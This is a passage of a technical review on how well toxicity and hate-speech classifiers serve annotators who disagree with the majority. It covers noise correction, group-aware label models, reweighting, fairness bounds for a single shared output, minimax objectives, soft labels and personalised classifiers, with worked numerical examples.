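For datasets without repeated labels, they use a model that learns from annotators with similar labels, and estimate p from how often it fails to predict a given person's label. They acknowledge that this works badly for someone whose opinions are stable but do not fit any group. The estimate may count that person's opinions as noise, so it is risky to use for measuring how well a classifier serves such people.

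The deconvolution corrects the split on each comment but does not identify whose labels were careless. With enough repeated labels from each annotator, a tester could apply the same algebra to one person. If the person's slips are unrelated to the classifier's errors,

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − p) / (1 − 2p)

Suppose a classifier has a measured accuracy of 0.70 for each of two annotators. The figure stays at 0.70 for the first, who never contradicts themselves. The second does so 32% of the time, which puts p, the chance that any one label is a mistake, at 0.20. Their corrected accuracy is 0.83, so the classifier serves them much better than the measured figure suggested.

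A spammer who always clicks "non-toxic" never contradicts themselves, so consistent labels do not prove that someone read the comments. A careful person can also be inconsistent. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who is undecided might accept either answer, yet the method counts their less frequent answer as wrong.

### Looking for agreement within a group

An unusual label is less likely to be careless when several people from the same group give it. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds a statistical model on this idea. The model extends MACE, an earlier model that assumes each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator spams. MACE can misclassify people as careless when their group holds a different opinion. NUTMEG avoids this by assuming that each item has a separate true label for each group.

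In NUTMEG, an annotator gives their group's true label with probability θ, called their competence. Otherwise they spam, choosing a label according to their own habits, regardless of the item. The model takes only the labels and each annotator's group as input, and estimates the competences, spamming habits and true labels that best explain the labels given.

For example, suppose two annotators from a minority group both label a comment "toxic". Each has a competence of 0.9 and chooses either label equally often when spamming. If the group's true label is "toxic", each annotator gives that label with probability 0.95, and both do with probability 0.90. If it is "non-toxic", they choose "toxic" only when spamming, so both do with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. Assuming both true labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the group finds the comment toxic is 99.7%. With a single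 "toxic" label from an annotator with a competence of 0.4, that probability would be only 70%.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data, where they knew who was spamming. They simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's true labels, while the other methods did worse as the groups disagreed more.

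Recovering a small group's opinion takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy. The Wikipedia data has about ten labels per comment, so NUTMEG probably would not reliably recover the opinions of the smallest groups in that data.

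Ivey and colleagues used real data to train classifiers to predict how annotators of each gender, age, race and level of education would judge a text. Cleaning the training labels with NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness ratings.

NUTMEG's weakness for measuring opinion-based bias is that the annotator groups must be known in advance. An annotator who sincerely disagrees with their group still looks like a spammer, and demographic traits explain little of the variation in how individuals judge comments. Grouping annotators by ADR would not solve this, because two people with the same ADR may dissent in opposite directions. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by labelling behaviour but have not tested this, and it could also create a group of spammers who share a habit.

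### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Whether an unusual label is a mistake also depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule. In prescriptive annotation, a label that differs from the others means the annotator misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear, but in descriptive annotation it may reflect a different opinion.

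They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Detailed guidelines made annotators agree much more, but a short definition did not. Annotators who received only the definition disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their opinions, so they apparently relied on their own judgement.

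A forum needs rule-based labels to train a classifier that enforces its policy, but it cannot use them to test whether the classifier serves users unequally. A classifier that followed the detailed guidelines would match nearly all the rule-based labels and appear to perform well for everyone, even though people's own opinions of the same posts differ widely. To test for bias, the forum would also have to collect labels that record those opinions.

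Even detailed guidelines have gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline an annotator relied on for each item, which most datasets don't keep. A reviewer could then check an unusual label against that guideline instead of guessing why the annotator chose it.

The Wikipedia data mixes the two approaches. Its rating scale refers to the reader's own reaction, so the ratings are opinions. But CrowdFlower screened annotators with test questions that had set answers. If any of those answers were debatable, the screening may have removed people who sincerely disagreed before anyone could measure how well a classifier performed for them.

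### Inequality from small samples

A tester can find inequality where there is none even if every label is sincere. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for every user in the long run, but each user labels only 20 comments. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a user's measured accuracy and their true accuracy, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.09

Among 1,000 such users, about 12 would have a measured accuracy of 100% by luck, and about 10 would have 55% or less. The measured dispersion across users would be about 0.09, although the true dispersion is 0. Averaging users within groups reduces this error. A group of ten such users has 200 labels and a standard error of 0.03, but smaller groups have larger errors.

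Lum and colleagues show that the expected variance across groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. A tester can therefore subtract the second term:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the observed dispersion across users with 20 labels each is 0.12, its variance is 0.0144. Subtracting 0.008 leaves 0.0064, so the corrected dispersion is 0.08. The subtraction can give a negative result when there is little real inequality, in which case *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) follows the convention of replacing it with zero. It also warns against comparing uncorrected figures across different ways of grouping people, since each grouping inflates the figure by a different amount. This applies to any comparison between a few large ADR groups and many small demographic ones.

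A common way to put an interval around the dispersion is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the statistic each time. But every redraw adds new noise to the noise already in the sample, so the results tend to lie above the true dispersion and the interval can miss it. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts both layers of noise. On a standard income dataset, the usual methods found statistically significant differences in performance between groups, but the corrected method did not.

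Calculating ADR and accuracy from the same labels creates another false pattern. Suppose every user truly dissents on 20% of comments and a classifier always returns the majority vote. By chance, some users will dissent on 2 of their 20 comments and others on 6. The tester would put them in different ADR groups and find accuracies of 90% and 70%, even though the classifier's long-run accuracy is 80% for every user. Careless clicks create the same pattern, because each one raises the person's ADR and lowers the accuracy measured for them.

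The remedy is to calculate ADR from one set of comments and accuracy from another, as Lowmanstone and colleagues did in their regression. In the example, both groups would then have an expected accuracy of 80%. But splitting the labels leaves fewer for each calculation, so some users end up in the wrong group and real differences look smaller than they are. For example, if half of users truly dissent 10% of the time and the other half 30%, the real gap is 20 percentage points. A tester who counts users as strong dissenters when they dissent on at least 3 of 10 labels would find an expected gap of only about 12 points. More labels per person would reduce this error.

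Confidence intervals also show how much data it takes to establish bias. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that a tester who observes a gap of five percentage points between two groups of equal size needs about 11,900 examples to conclude with 95% confidence that there is a bias. The calculation uses a bound that holds for any pattern of errors and assumes the greatest possible variance. If the accuracies are 80% and 75%, an ordinary approximation gives only about 1,070 independent examples. But the labels in a toxicity dataset are not independent, because each person gives many of them, so a thousand labels from five people are weak evidence of how the classifier serves anyone else.

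Multilevel models can account for this dependence by estimating how much labels vary between people and between items at the same time. Ordinary regression treats each label as a separate piece of evidence, even when several labels come from the same person or concern the same conversation. Multilevel models can also estimate effects for combinations of traits, such as being both a woman and South Asian. Homan and colleagues used them to study 252 annotators who judged 1,340 chatbot conversations, with 60 to 104 annotators per conversation.

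For small groups, the most useful feature of these models is that they pull uncertain estimates towards the overall average. In a simple version, the estimate for a user is

overall average + w × (user's measured accuracy − overall average)

where w is the true variance between users divided by the sum of that variance and the user's squared standard error. Suppose the average is 0.80, users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, and one user has a measured accuracy of 0.60. With 20 labels, w is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.75. With 200 labels, w is 0.76 and the estimate is 0.65. This prevents a few unlucky labels from looking like bias, but it also makes a user whom the classifier really does fail look better served until enough labels accumulate. A tester should therefore report the range of plausible values along with the estimate.

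### Annotators as stand-ins for users

Even reliable measurements of annotators may be poor evidence about users who never labelled anything. The difference between annotators and users matters more when a tester compares a classifier with individual opinions rather than majority votes because, as Gordon and colleagues note, combining labels can mask some of the differences between two populations.

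People who do small paid tasks online are not a random sample of a forum's readers, and very few of those who labelled the Wikipedia data were over 60. Röttger and colleagues argue that a dataset's creators should first decide whose opinions it should represent. They estimate that capturing a representative range of opinions takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, but most datasets have far fewer. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

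Annotators judge comments without the surrounding conversation, while a reader may know who wrote a comment, whom it addresses and what came before. An annotator might object to an insult that regular readers recognise as a joke between friends, or miss the hostility in a polite reply. A careful, sincere label can therefore differ from the one the same person would give as a reader. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* recommends describing the author, audience and setting to annotators.

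The paper also warns that users and comments may change, so developers may need to collect new labels. If a hobbyist forum later attracts teenagers, its classifier's real performance could become more unequal even though the classifier and test set stay the same. Because researchers often cannot contact the original annotators again, the paper advises collecting more information about them at the start than the first test requires, as far as the budget allows.

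When annotators and users differ in known ways, a developer can give more weight to labels from groups that the dataset underrepresents. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique from opinion polling. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. Suppose group A makes up two thirds of annotators and group B one third, but each is half of the population. The weights are 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.33 = 1.5 for B. Only the ratio matters, so PAIR rescales the weights to 1 and 2 by keeping one copy of each label from A and two of each label from B.

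To test PAIR, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive. They trained one classifier on balanced labels, two on labels that overrepresented the less easily offended type, and one on unbalanced labels corrected with PAIR. They measured how far each classifier's scores were from the share of annotators who found a tweet offensive. The two uncorrected classifiers did worse the more the two types differed, while the corrected one stayed close to the balanced one. F1 scores, which depend only on the final yes-or-no output, barely differed. A test of final outputs alone could therefore miss the effect of an unrepresentative pool of annotators.

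PAIR did not help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, probably because too few of the labels were positive, but it showed signs of helping on tweets where annotators were closely divided. Conditions in the simulation were favourable to the method because membership of a known group was the only systematic difference between people. In practice, a developer needs accurate information about both annotators and users, and weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to how people label. Weighting by age, for example, does little for dissenters spread evenly across age groups. Eckman and colleagues did not test whether PAIR makes performance more equal across groups.

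A tester could use the same weights when measuring bias, but doing so may change who counts as a dissenter. Suppose eight younger and two older annotators label a comment, and two of the younger annotators and both older ones find it toxic. The unweighted vote is 6–4 for "non-toxic". If half of the forum's readers are older, each younger annotator's label gets a weight of 0.625 and each older annotator's label gets 2.5. The weighted share of "toxic" labels is then 62.5%, so the majority label becomes "toxic" and the comment's contribution to every annotator's ADR changes.

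Large weights also make the results depend on very few people. If a fifth of a forum's readers were over 60, each of the 30 annotators in that age band would need a weight of about 24. The average from the 3,591 annotators with background information would be about as precise as one from 660 equally weighted people. One careless annotator over 60 would count as much as about 30 younger ones. Copying that person's labels, as PAIR does, adds no evidence about what other older readers think. Weighting also can't add an opinion that is common among users but that nobody in the pool holds.

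## What one output for everyone can achieve

A classifier that gives everyone the same output cannot suit two readers who disagree. This limits how accurate it can be and how equally it can perform across readers, however much data its developers collect. Better sampling and weighting make a measurement of bias more reliable, but they don't remove this limit, because the readers still disagree.

### Two users who disagree

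Suppose users u and v label the same items and disagree on a share d of them. Let e_u and e_v be the classifier's error rates for the two users, so that each is 1 minus per-user accuracy. Then

e_u + e_v ≥ d

|e_u − e_v| ≤ d

To see why, take the items on which the users agree. The output is either right for both or wrong for both, and b is the share of all items on which it is wrong for both. On a disputed item with two categories, the output matches one user and fails the other. If d_u is the share of all items that are disputed and go against u, and d_v the share that go against v, then d_u + d_v = d and

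e_u = b + d_u

e_v = b + d_v

The two error rates add up to 2b + d, which is at least d, so at least one user has an error rate of d/2 or more. The rates differ by d_u − d_v, whose absolute value is at most d. With more than two categories, an output can be wrong for both users on a disputed item, which may raise the sum, but both bounds still hold.

If two readers disagree on 20% of comments, at least one of them will get the wrong output on at least 10%. Better training can reduce b but not d. Careless labels inflate d, and methods such as disagreement deconvolution can remove part of that inflation. Where readers still disagree, a shared output can match only one side.

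### What equality costs the majority

Suppose 80% of a forum's users belong to group A and 20% to group B. Everyone agrees with the rest of their own group, the two groups disagree on 20% of comments, and the developer knows exactly what each group thinks.

| Classifier | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows A | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Follows each group on half of the disputed comments | 90% | 90% | 90% |
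| Always follows B | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Perfect personalised classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Always following A gives the highest average accuracy of any shared output. For each comment, an output is right for the users who chose that label, so the most common label is right for the most users. If everyone labels every comment, choosing the most common label each time maximises average accuracy.

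Splitting the disputed comments evenly removes the inequality, but the majority loses more correct outputs in total than the minority gains. With 100 users and 100 comments, the 80 users in A each lose 10 correct outputs (800 in total), while the 20 users in B each gain 10 (200 in total). Each percentage point that B gains lowers A's score by one point and the average by 0.6 points. The average falls most when the minority is small, and it doesn't fall at all when the groups are the same size, because every way of settling the disputed comments then gives an average of 90%.

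This trade-off applies fully only to a classifier that makes no other mistakes. On average, about 92% of a comment's binary labels in the Wikipedia data match the majority, so that is the most a shared output could match. The classifiers in Balayn's thesis matched between 69% and 77%. Some of those tests used balanced data, for which the maximum is lower, but accuracy could probably still have been improved for dissenters and the majority at the same time.

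### More than two users

Each user's labels can be written as a string, with 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. A classifier's outputs also form a string, and its distance from a user's string is the number of errors the classifier makes for that user. The smallest possible number of errors for the worst-served user is therefore the radius of the smallest ball that contains every user's string. Finding the centre of that ball is the Closest String problem, which *Can You Solve Closest String Faster than Exhaustive Search?* (Abboud, 2023) describes as finding the best string to represent a set.

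In the earlier example, Ana's labels are 11001, Ben's are 10001 and Chloe's are 01100. Ben and Chloe disagree on four of the five comments, so any single output gives at least one of them two or more errors. With the output 11101, no one gets more than two.

| Output | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 11001 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 73% |
| Best for the worst-served user, 11101 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
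| Coin toss wherever Ben and Chloe disagree | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last row gives expected accuracies. Without randomization, the output can't be equally accurate for Ana and Ben. They disagree on one comment, so any fixed output makes exactly one more error for one than for the other.

Comparing users only in pairs can underestimate how many errors a single output must make for someone. Suppose four people label three comments. One finds none of them toxic, and each of the others finds a different pair toxic. Any two people disagree on two comments, so the bound for pairs would allow an output with only one error for each person. But each of the eight possible outputs makes at least two errors for someone.

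Dargaj, Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg (2026), in *Binary k-Center under a Hard Threshold with Applications to Delegated Voting*, note that Closest String is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fast methods can still get close to the best radius. They study whether a few strings can represent people so that everyone agrees with at least one string on some minimum share of issues. They suggest that the strings could stand for a small set of AI models that together serve a whole society. A forum could similarly offer two classifiers and let readers choose. Two classifiers that always gave opposite outputs would guarantee everyone at least 50% accuracy from one of them, but a coin toss would give the same accuracy on average. When people have labelled only some of the items, it is also NP-hard to determine whether any pair can guarantee everyone a given accuracy above 50%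 but below 100%.

### Average, equal or worst-case accuracy

A developer can aim for the highest average accuracy, for equal accuracy, or for the highest accuracy for the worst-served user. The last two aims lead to the same result for groups A and B, 90% for both, but to different results for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Moving from the second row of the table to the third makes accuracy equal by lowering Ana's by 20 percentage points without raising anyone else's. This kind of change is the basis of the levelling-down objection to equality.

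Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that this holds in general. Suppose a classifier has the same error rate g for every group. Its largest group error is g, so a classifier that minimizes the largest group error has an error rate of at most g for every group, and may have a lower rate for some.

Their training method gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data and trains a classifier to minimise the weighted error. It then raises the weights of the groups with the most errors and trains again. In the 80/20 example, the first classifier would agree with A. B's weight would grow until it overtook A's, the next classifier would agree with B, and the weights would then stay roughly equal. The method's final output comes from one of these classifiers chosen at random, so after many rounds of training it would agree with A on about half of the disputed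 comments and with B on the rest.

Minimising the largest group error can leave several classifiers tied. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-largest group error, then the third, and so on. If one classifier has accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for three groups and another has 0.60 for all three, this rule selects the first.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) connects this aim to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society maximises the welfare of its worst-off group. The paper also gives a practical reason for it. Users who get poor results may leave, and the next version of the classifier is then trained on data without their opinions, so it serves the remaining members of their group even worse.

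In one of their examples, 90% of users want the output −1 and 10% want 1, and each user's loss is the distance from the output to what they want. Minimising the average loss gives an output of about −1, while minimising the worse-off group's loss gives 0. A toxicity classifier has no such midpoint, because a comment is either shown or hidden. It can compromise only by matching some users' opinions on some comments and other users' opinions on others.

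Other tasks offer more room for compromise. Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems with workers who had to type tweets in either African American or Standard American English. Training for the worst case raised median satisfaction among those typing the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and lowered it only slightly for the others.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the reward model was 67% accurate for one and 70% for the other. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it was 72% accurate for the first and 42% for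 the second, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then gave each group its own reward model and trained a single language model to raise the score of whichever group was worse off. In this test, judges preferred its answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A written answer can please both groups, for example by being both positive and short, but no single yes-or-no label can satisfy both sides when they disagree about a comment.

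Protecting the worst-served user also gives a single person a lot of influence. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (2016) describes 1,000 people electing a committee of two. Of these, 998 vote for candidates A₁ and A₂, one votes for A₁ and B₂, and one votes for B₁ and B₂. The minimax method, which minimises the largest distance between the committee and any ballot, elects A₁ and B₂. Almost everyone loses one of their choices because of one ballot. In a toxicity dataset, that one person could be a spammer, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or malicious data can look just like a minority. Protecting the worst-served group instead of the worst-served individual reduces this risk if the group is large enough.

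A developer can also choose a point between these aims. Diana and colleagues describe a version of their method that minimises average error while keeping every group's error within a limit. With a limit of 15% in the 80/20 example, the classifier would follow A on three quarters of the disputed comments, giving an accuracy of 95% for A, 85% for B and 93% for the average user. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists several possible minimums, including that nobody should do worse than under a random model. Always following A easily meets that minimum, since B still gets 80%. A stricter minimum is the highest accuracy that everyone can have at once, which is 90% here.

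A high average does not guarantee a minority anything unless the developer also sets a minimum for every group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies how to divide a limited budget for human feedback, proves that maximising average benefit can leave a group with almost nothing even when the budget could meet every group's needs. The right minimum cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on how much the developer thinks the majority should give up.

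### Classifiers on disputed comments

The bounds describe the best possible classifier, and real classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* presents 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The study tested MARBERT and AraBERT, two Arabic language models trained on the majority votes, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model that received a definition of sexism and some labelled examples.

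These models contradicted the majority on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments, compared with 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. Even a classifier that always predicted the majority label would match only two of the three annotators on each disputed comment, or 67% of the labels. A model that contradicts the majority on a share q of disputed comments matches 2/3 − q/3 of the labels, so these models matched about 52% to 57%, little better than a coin toss. Each error on a unanimous comment contradicted all three annotators, so correcting it would help everyone.

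The Moroccan annotators show how the choice of aim can change which model looks best.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments labelled sexist | 34.8% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 47.4% |
| Per-user accuracy of AraBERT | 75.5% | 76.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| Per-user accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.1% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 80.2% |

Annotators 1 and 3 must disagree on at least 19.2% of the comments, because the shares they labelled "sexist" differ by 19.2 percentage points. Any shared output therefore has an error rate of at least 9.6% for one of them. Both models' error rates are well above that minimum. GPT-5.6 Terra is more accurate on average, but it tends to flag too many comments, which suits the two annotators who also flag more. AraBERT is almost equally accurate for all three and slightly better for the worst-served annotator, although a difference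 of two percentage points on 465 comments could be due to chance.

### Publishing the split

A forum could publish an estimate of how readers would label a comment, such as "60% would call this toxic", instead of choosing one label. Classifiers trained on soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each category, produce such estimates.

An estimate of this kind is more informative than "toxic", and it lowers both the average error and the inequality between readers who disagree. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "non-toxic" as 0, publishing 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.16 for the 60% of readers who find the comment toxic and 0.36 for the other 40%, an average of 0.24. Publishing 1 gives errors of 0 and 1, an average of 0.40. However, the forum still has to show or hide the comment, and it can't tell from the estimate which readers are in the 40%.

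Readers could choose their own thresholds, so that cautious readers hide any comment that at least 30% of people find toxic and others hide only those above 70%. This works if readers differ in how strict they are, but not if they object to different things. If all the women object only to one comment and an equal number of men object only to another, both comments score 50%, so any threshold hides both or neither.

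Training on soft labels also has a drawback. In the Arabic study, it usually brought the models' estimates closer to the annotators' split on disputed comments but moved them further from it on unanimous ones. The models' predictions had shifted towards the middle on both kinds of comment, and the models were poor at identifying which comments people would dispute.

Developers may not need to retrain a classifier to get most of the benefit. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people had rated the severity of each comment, and all five agreed on only 4.1%. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on majority votes and one on the split between annotators. They measured how well each model matched the actual split using the Brier score, which is based on squared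 errors and is 0 for a perfect match.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 0.294 |
| The same, with its overconfidence reduced | 0.182 |
| The same, adjusted to fit the annotators' splits | 0.144 |
| Trained on the splits, then adjusted in the same way | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible with five labels per comment | 0.069 |

The adjustment has only 12 parameters and leaves the trained model unchanged. It worked almost as well when fitted to one label per comment. Before adjustment, the model trained on splits scored 0.155, slightly worse than the adjusted majority-vote model. In two other datasets, on irony and abuse of chatbots, reducing overconfidence again brought most of the improvement, and training on splits added a little.

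However, the adjustment rarely changed which severity level the model gave the highest probability. A forum that acts on that level would therefore treat almost every comment as before and fail the same users. The model's uncertainty about a comment was also barely better than chance at predicting whether the comment divided the annotators.

Training a shared classifier on soft labels can bring a fairness measure closer to its target for some groups without narrowing the gaps between groups. The master's thesis *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning* (van Raalte, 2024) compared hate speech classifiers trained on majority votes and on soft labels, both about 80% accurate. It measured favouritism towards groups of annotators with a ratio that should be close to 1. With soft labels, the ratio rose from between 0.70 and 0.75 to between 0.91 and 0.94 for Asian, Black and Latin annotators, who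 were underrepresented in the data. It rose by a similar amount for the other groups, for example from 0.88 to 1.07 for white annotators and from 0.99 to 1.25 for young men. As a result, the gap between racial groups hardly changed, and the gap between age and gender groups widened. The ratios may have risen simply because the soft-label model flagged more tweets for everyone.

In the irony dataset, Bisharat and colleagues found that men and women called similar shares of texts ironic, 32% and 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of texts. By the bound for two users, giving each text a single label must therefore contradict the majority of at least one group on at least 13% of texts. Compared with an adjusted majority-vote model, training on the split improved the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.205 for men and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women. The gap between them stayed at about 0.04.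 Part of this gap may exist because women's labels were fewer or more varied, and so harder to match. But where men and women disagree about a text, moving a shared estimate closer to women's judgements moves it further from men's.

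## Whether predicting each user's judgement closes the gap

A personalised classifier can avoid the limit on a shared output because it can show a comment to one reader and hide it from another. But to close the gap between users, it has to learn what dissenters think from the labels they have given and apply each prediction to the right reader. The main designs differ in how they attempt this.

### What goes in and what comes out

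| Design | Input | Output | Needed for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics as inputs | The comment and the user's traits | A label for people with those traits | The user's traits |
| One head per annotator | The comment | A separate label for each annotator | Labels from that user and more training |
| Jury learning | The comment and a chosen mix of annotators | One verdict from the simulated jury | A decision about who should be on the jury |
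| Agreement clusters | The comment | A label for each cluster of annotators | Enough labels to place the user in a cluster |

Balayn's classifier calculates its score from a sum that includes a fixed amount for each of the reader's traits. If a comment's words give a sum of −0.3, and one reader's traits add 0.5 while another's subtract 0.2, the scores are 0.55 and 0.38. The classifier labels the comment toxic for the first reader but not the second. In effect, each combination of traits has its own threshold, and everyone who shares the combination gets the same output for a given comment.

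*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) instead gave each annotator a separate output. Its BERT-based network has the same structure as the baseline that Orlikowski and colleagues later used. Everyone's labels train a shared part, and each annotator's labels also train their own small final layer, called a head. Two heads can weigh the same features in opposite ways, so this design can represent readers who object to different things, but only if those readers have already labelled texts.

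Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts how each annotator would label a text, but it lets the developer choose explicitly whose predictions count. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the method needs data on annotators' traits, such as gender, race, politics and religiosity, and selects jurors to represent each group. A forum could decide, for example, that half of the jury for comments about a religion should practise it. The jury then gives one verdict, so readers get different outputs only if the forum chooses different juries for them.

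Belay and colleagues cluster annotators who label alike and train one output per cluster. For each pair of annotators, they calculate agreement on the texts both have labelled, usually corrected for chance, and subtract it from 1 to get a distance. They then use k-means to sort the annotators into a few clusters, usually three. This method requires no demographic information, and a cluster provides more training labels than one person. However, the most common label within a cluster becomes the cluster's label, so the majority can still outvote members who disagree.

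### Demographics as inputs

Balayn compared a classifier trained on majority votes with the two trained on individual labels and demographics. One of the two took demographic traits as numbers, and the other took them as yes-or-no inputs. The equality scores below are 1 minus the dispersion, and group performance is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| | Majority votes | Individual labels, traits as numbers | Individual labels, yes-or-no traits |
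|---|---|---|---|
| Equality across ADR groups | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| Mean performance across ADR groups | 0.641 | 0.568 | 0.613 |
| Equality across demographic groups | 0.932 | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| Mean performance across demographic groups | 0.693 | 0.593 | 0.636 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.6% | 77.1% | 73.8% |

When traits were entered as numbers, some of the gain in equality across ADR groups came with worse average performance. Equality across demographic groups fell much more than equality across ADR groups rose. Rare groups do not fully explain this drop. Balayn repeated the demographic comparison on a restricted set of groups, and the equality score still fell from 0.988 to 0.884 with traits as numbers and to 0.789 with yes-or-no inputs.

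Overall accuracy rose while group performance fell, probably because the personalised classifier flagged fewer comments. Most labels in the data are "non-toxic", so a classifier that flags less can gain overall accuracy even if it misses many more toxic comments. Group performance gives both categories equal weight, so those misses lower it more. Balayn does not report true positive and true negative rates separately for this comparison. If about 14% of the test labels were "toxic", the published averages would fit true positive rates of about 67% for the majority-trained classifier and 34% for the one with traits as numbers, and true negative rates of about 71% and 84%.

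On these estimates, readers would see many more of the comments they find toxic. The change may also account for some of the added equality, since a program that never flags anything treats all users equally. Forum operators who checked only overall accuracy and equality across ADR groups would see both improve and might not notice that their filter was missing many more toxic comments.

The demographic inputs may not have caused the gain in equality. When Balayn trained a classifier on individual labels without demographics, it performed more equally across groups than one trained on majority votes, but worse on average. Adding demographics raised mean performance but lowered equality. She explains that the classifier learned the more popular labels better but still could not learn the least popular ones. She also notes that individual labels provide more training examples than majority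 votes, which may account for part of the improvement over majority training.

Another possible explanation is that Balayn balanced the training data so that unpopular labels were as common as popular ones. A classifier that can't tell users apart then gets conflicting labels and learns less about what most people think. As it gets worse at predicting the majority's labels, its accuracy becomes more equal across users, even if it has learned nothing about individual dissenters.

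None of the other ways Balayn balanced the training data was best on every measure. Keeping the original mix of popular and unpopular labels raised equality across demographic groups by about 0.2, but adding demographics then made little difference to the results. Balancing clear and ambiguous comments raised mean performance but lowered equality.

In a more encouraging comparison in the thesis, personalisation helped both dissenters and the majority. Accuracy rose by five points for the few annotators who dissented 30% to 40% of the time, and from 0.71 to 0.74 for the 64% of users who very often agreed with the majority, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 12 percentage points to 10. Balayn concluded that the available traits could not account for all the differences between users and suggested identifying each user instead.

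### One head per annotator

Davani and colleagues tested that approach on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 annotators had labelled each post as hate speech or not. The heads predicted individual annotators' labels with an F1 score of 63.2, compared with 60.9 for 18 separate networks. Sharing most of the network also cut training time from 158 minutes to 22, about two minutes more than an ordinary classifier needed.

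These scores do not show that the heads predicted annotators' labels better than a shared output would have, because the researchers tested the ordinary classifier only against majority votes. They also pooled all the annotators' labels to calculate the F1 score of 63.2, so the heads could have predicted dissenters' labels poorly. The researchers mainly wanted to produce a single label by taking the majority vote of the heads. This vote matched the annotators' majority better than the ordinary classifier did, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3.

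Each head needs enough examples from its annotator. In a second dataset, of Reddit posts labelled for emotion, 29 of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six had given fewer than 100. Each emotion was rare, so some heads had no positive examples to learn from. When Davani and colleagues removed the 29 annotators, the heads' combined vote beat the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions, up from two. A forum can't do the same, because it would have to exclude the users it has the least data on.

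Predicting a dissenter's judgement correctly does not help that person if the system combines the prediction with everyone else's. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained three BERT classifiers. The first learned from majority votes, the second learned from the split between annotators, and the third had a separate head to predict the labels of each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the probabilities from all 106 heads to get the third classifier's final output.

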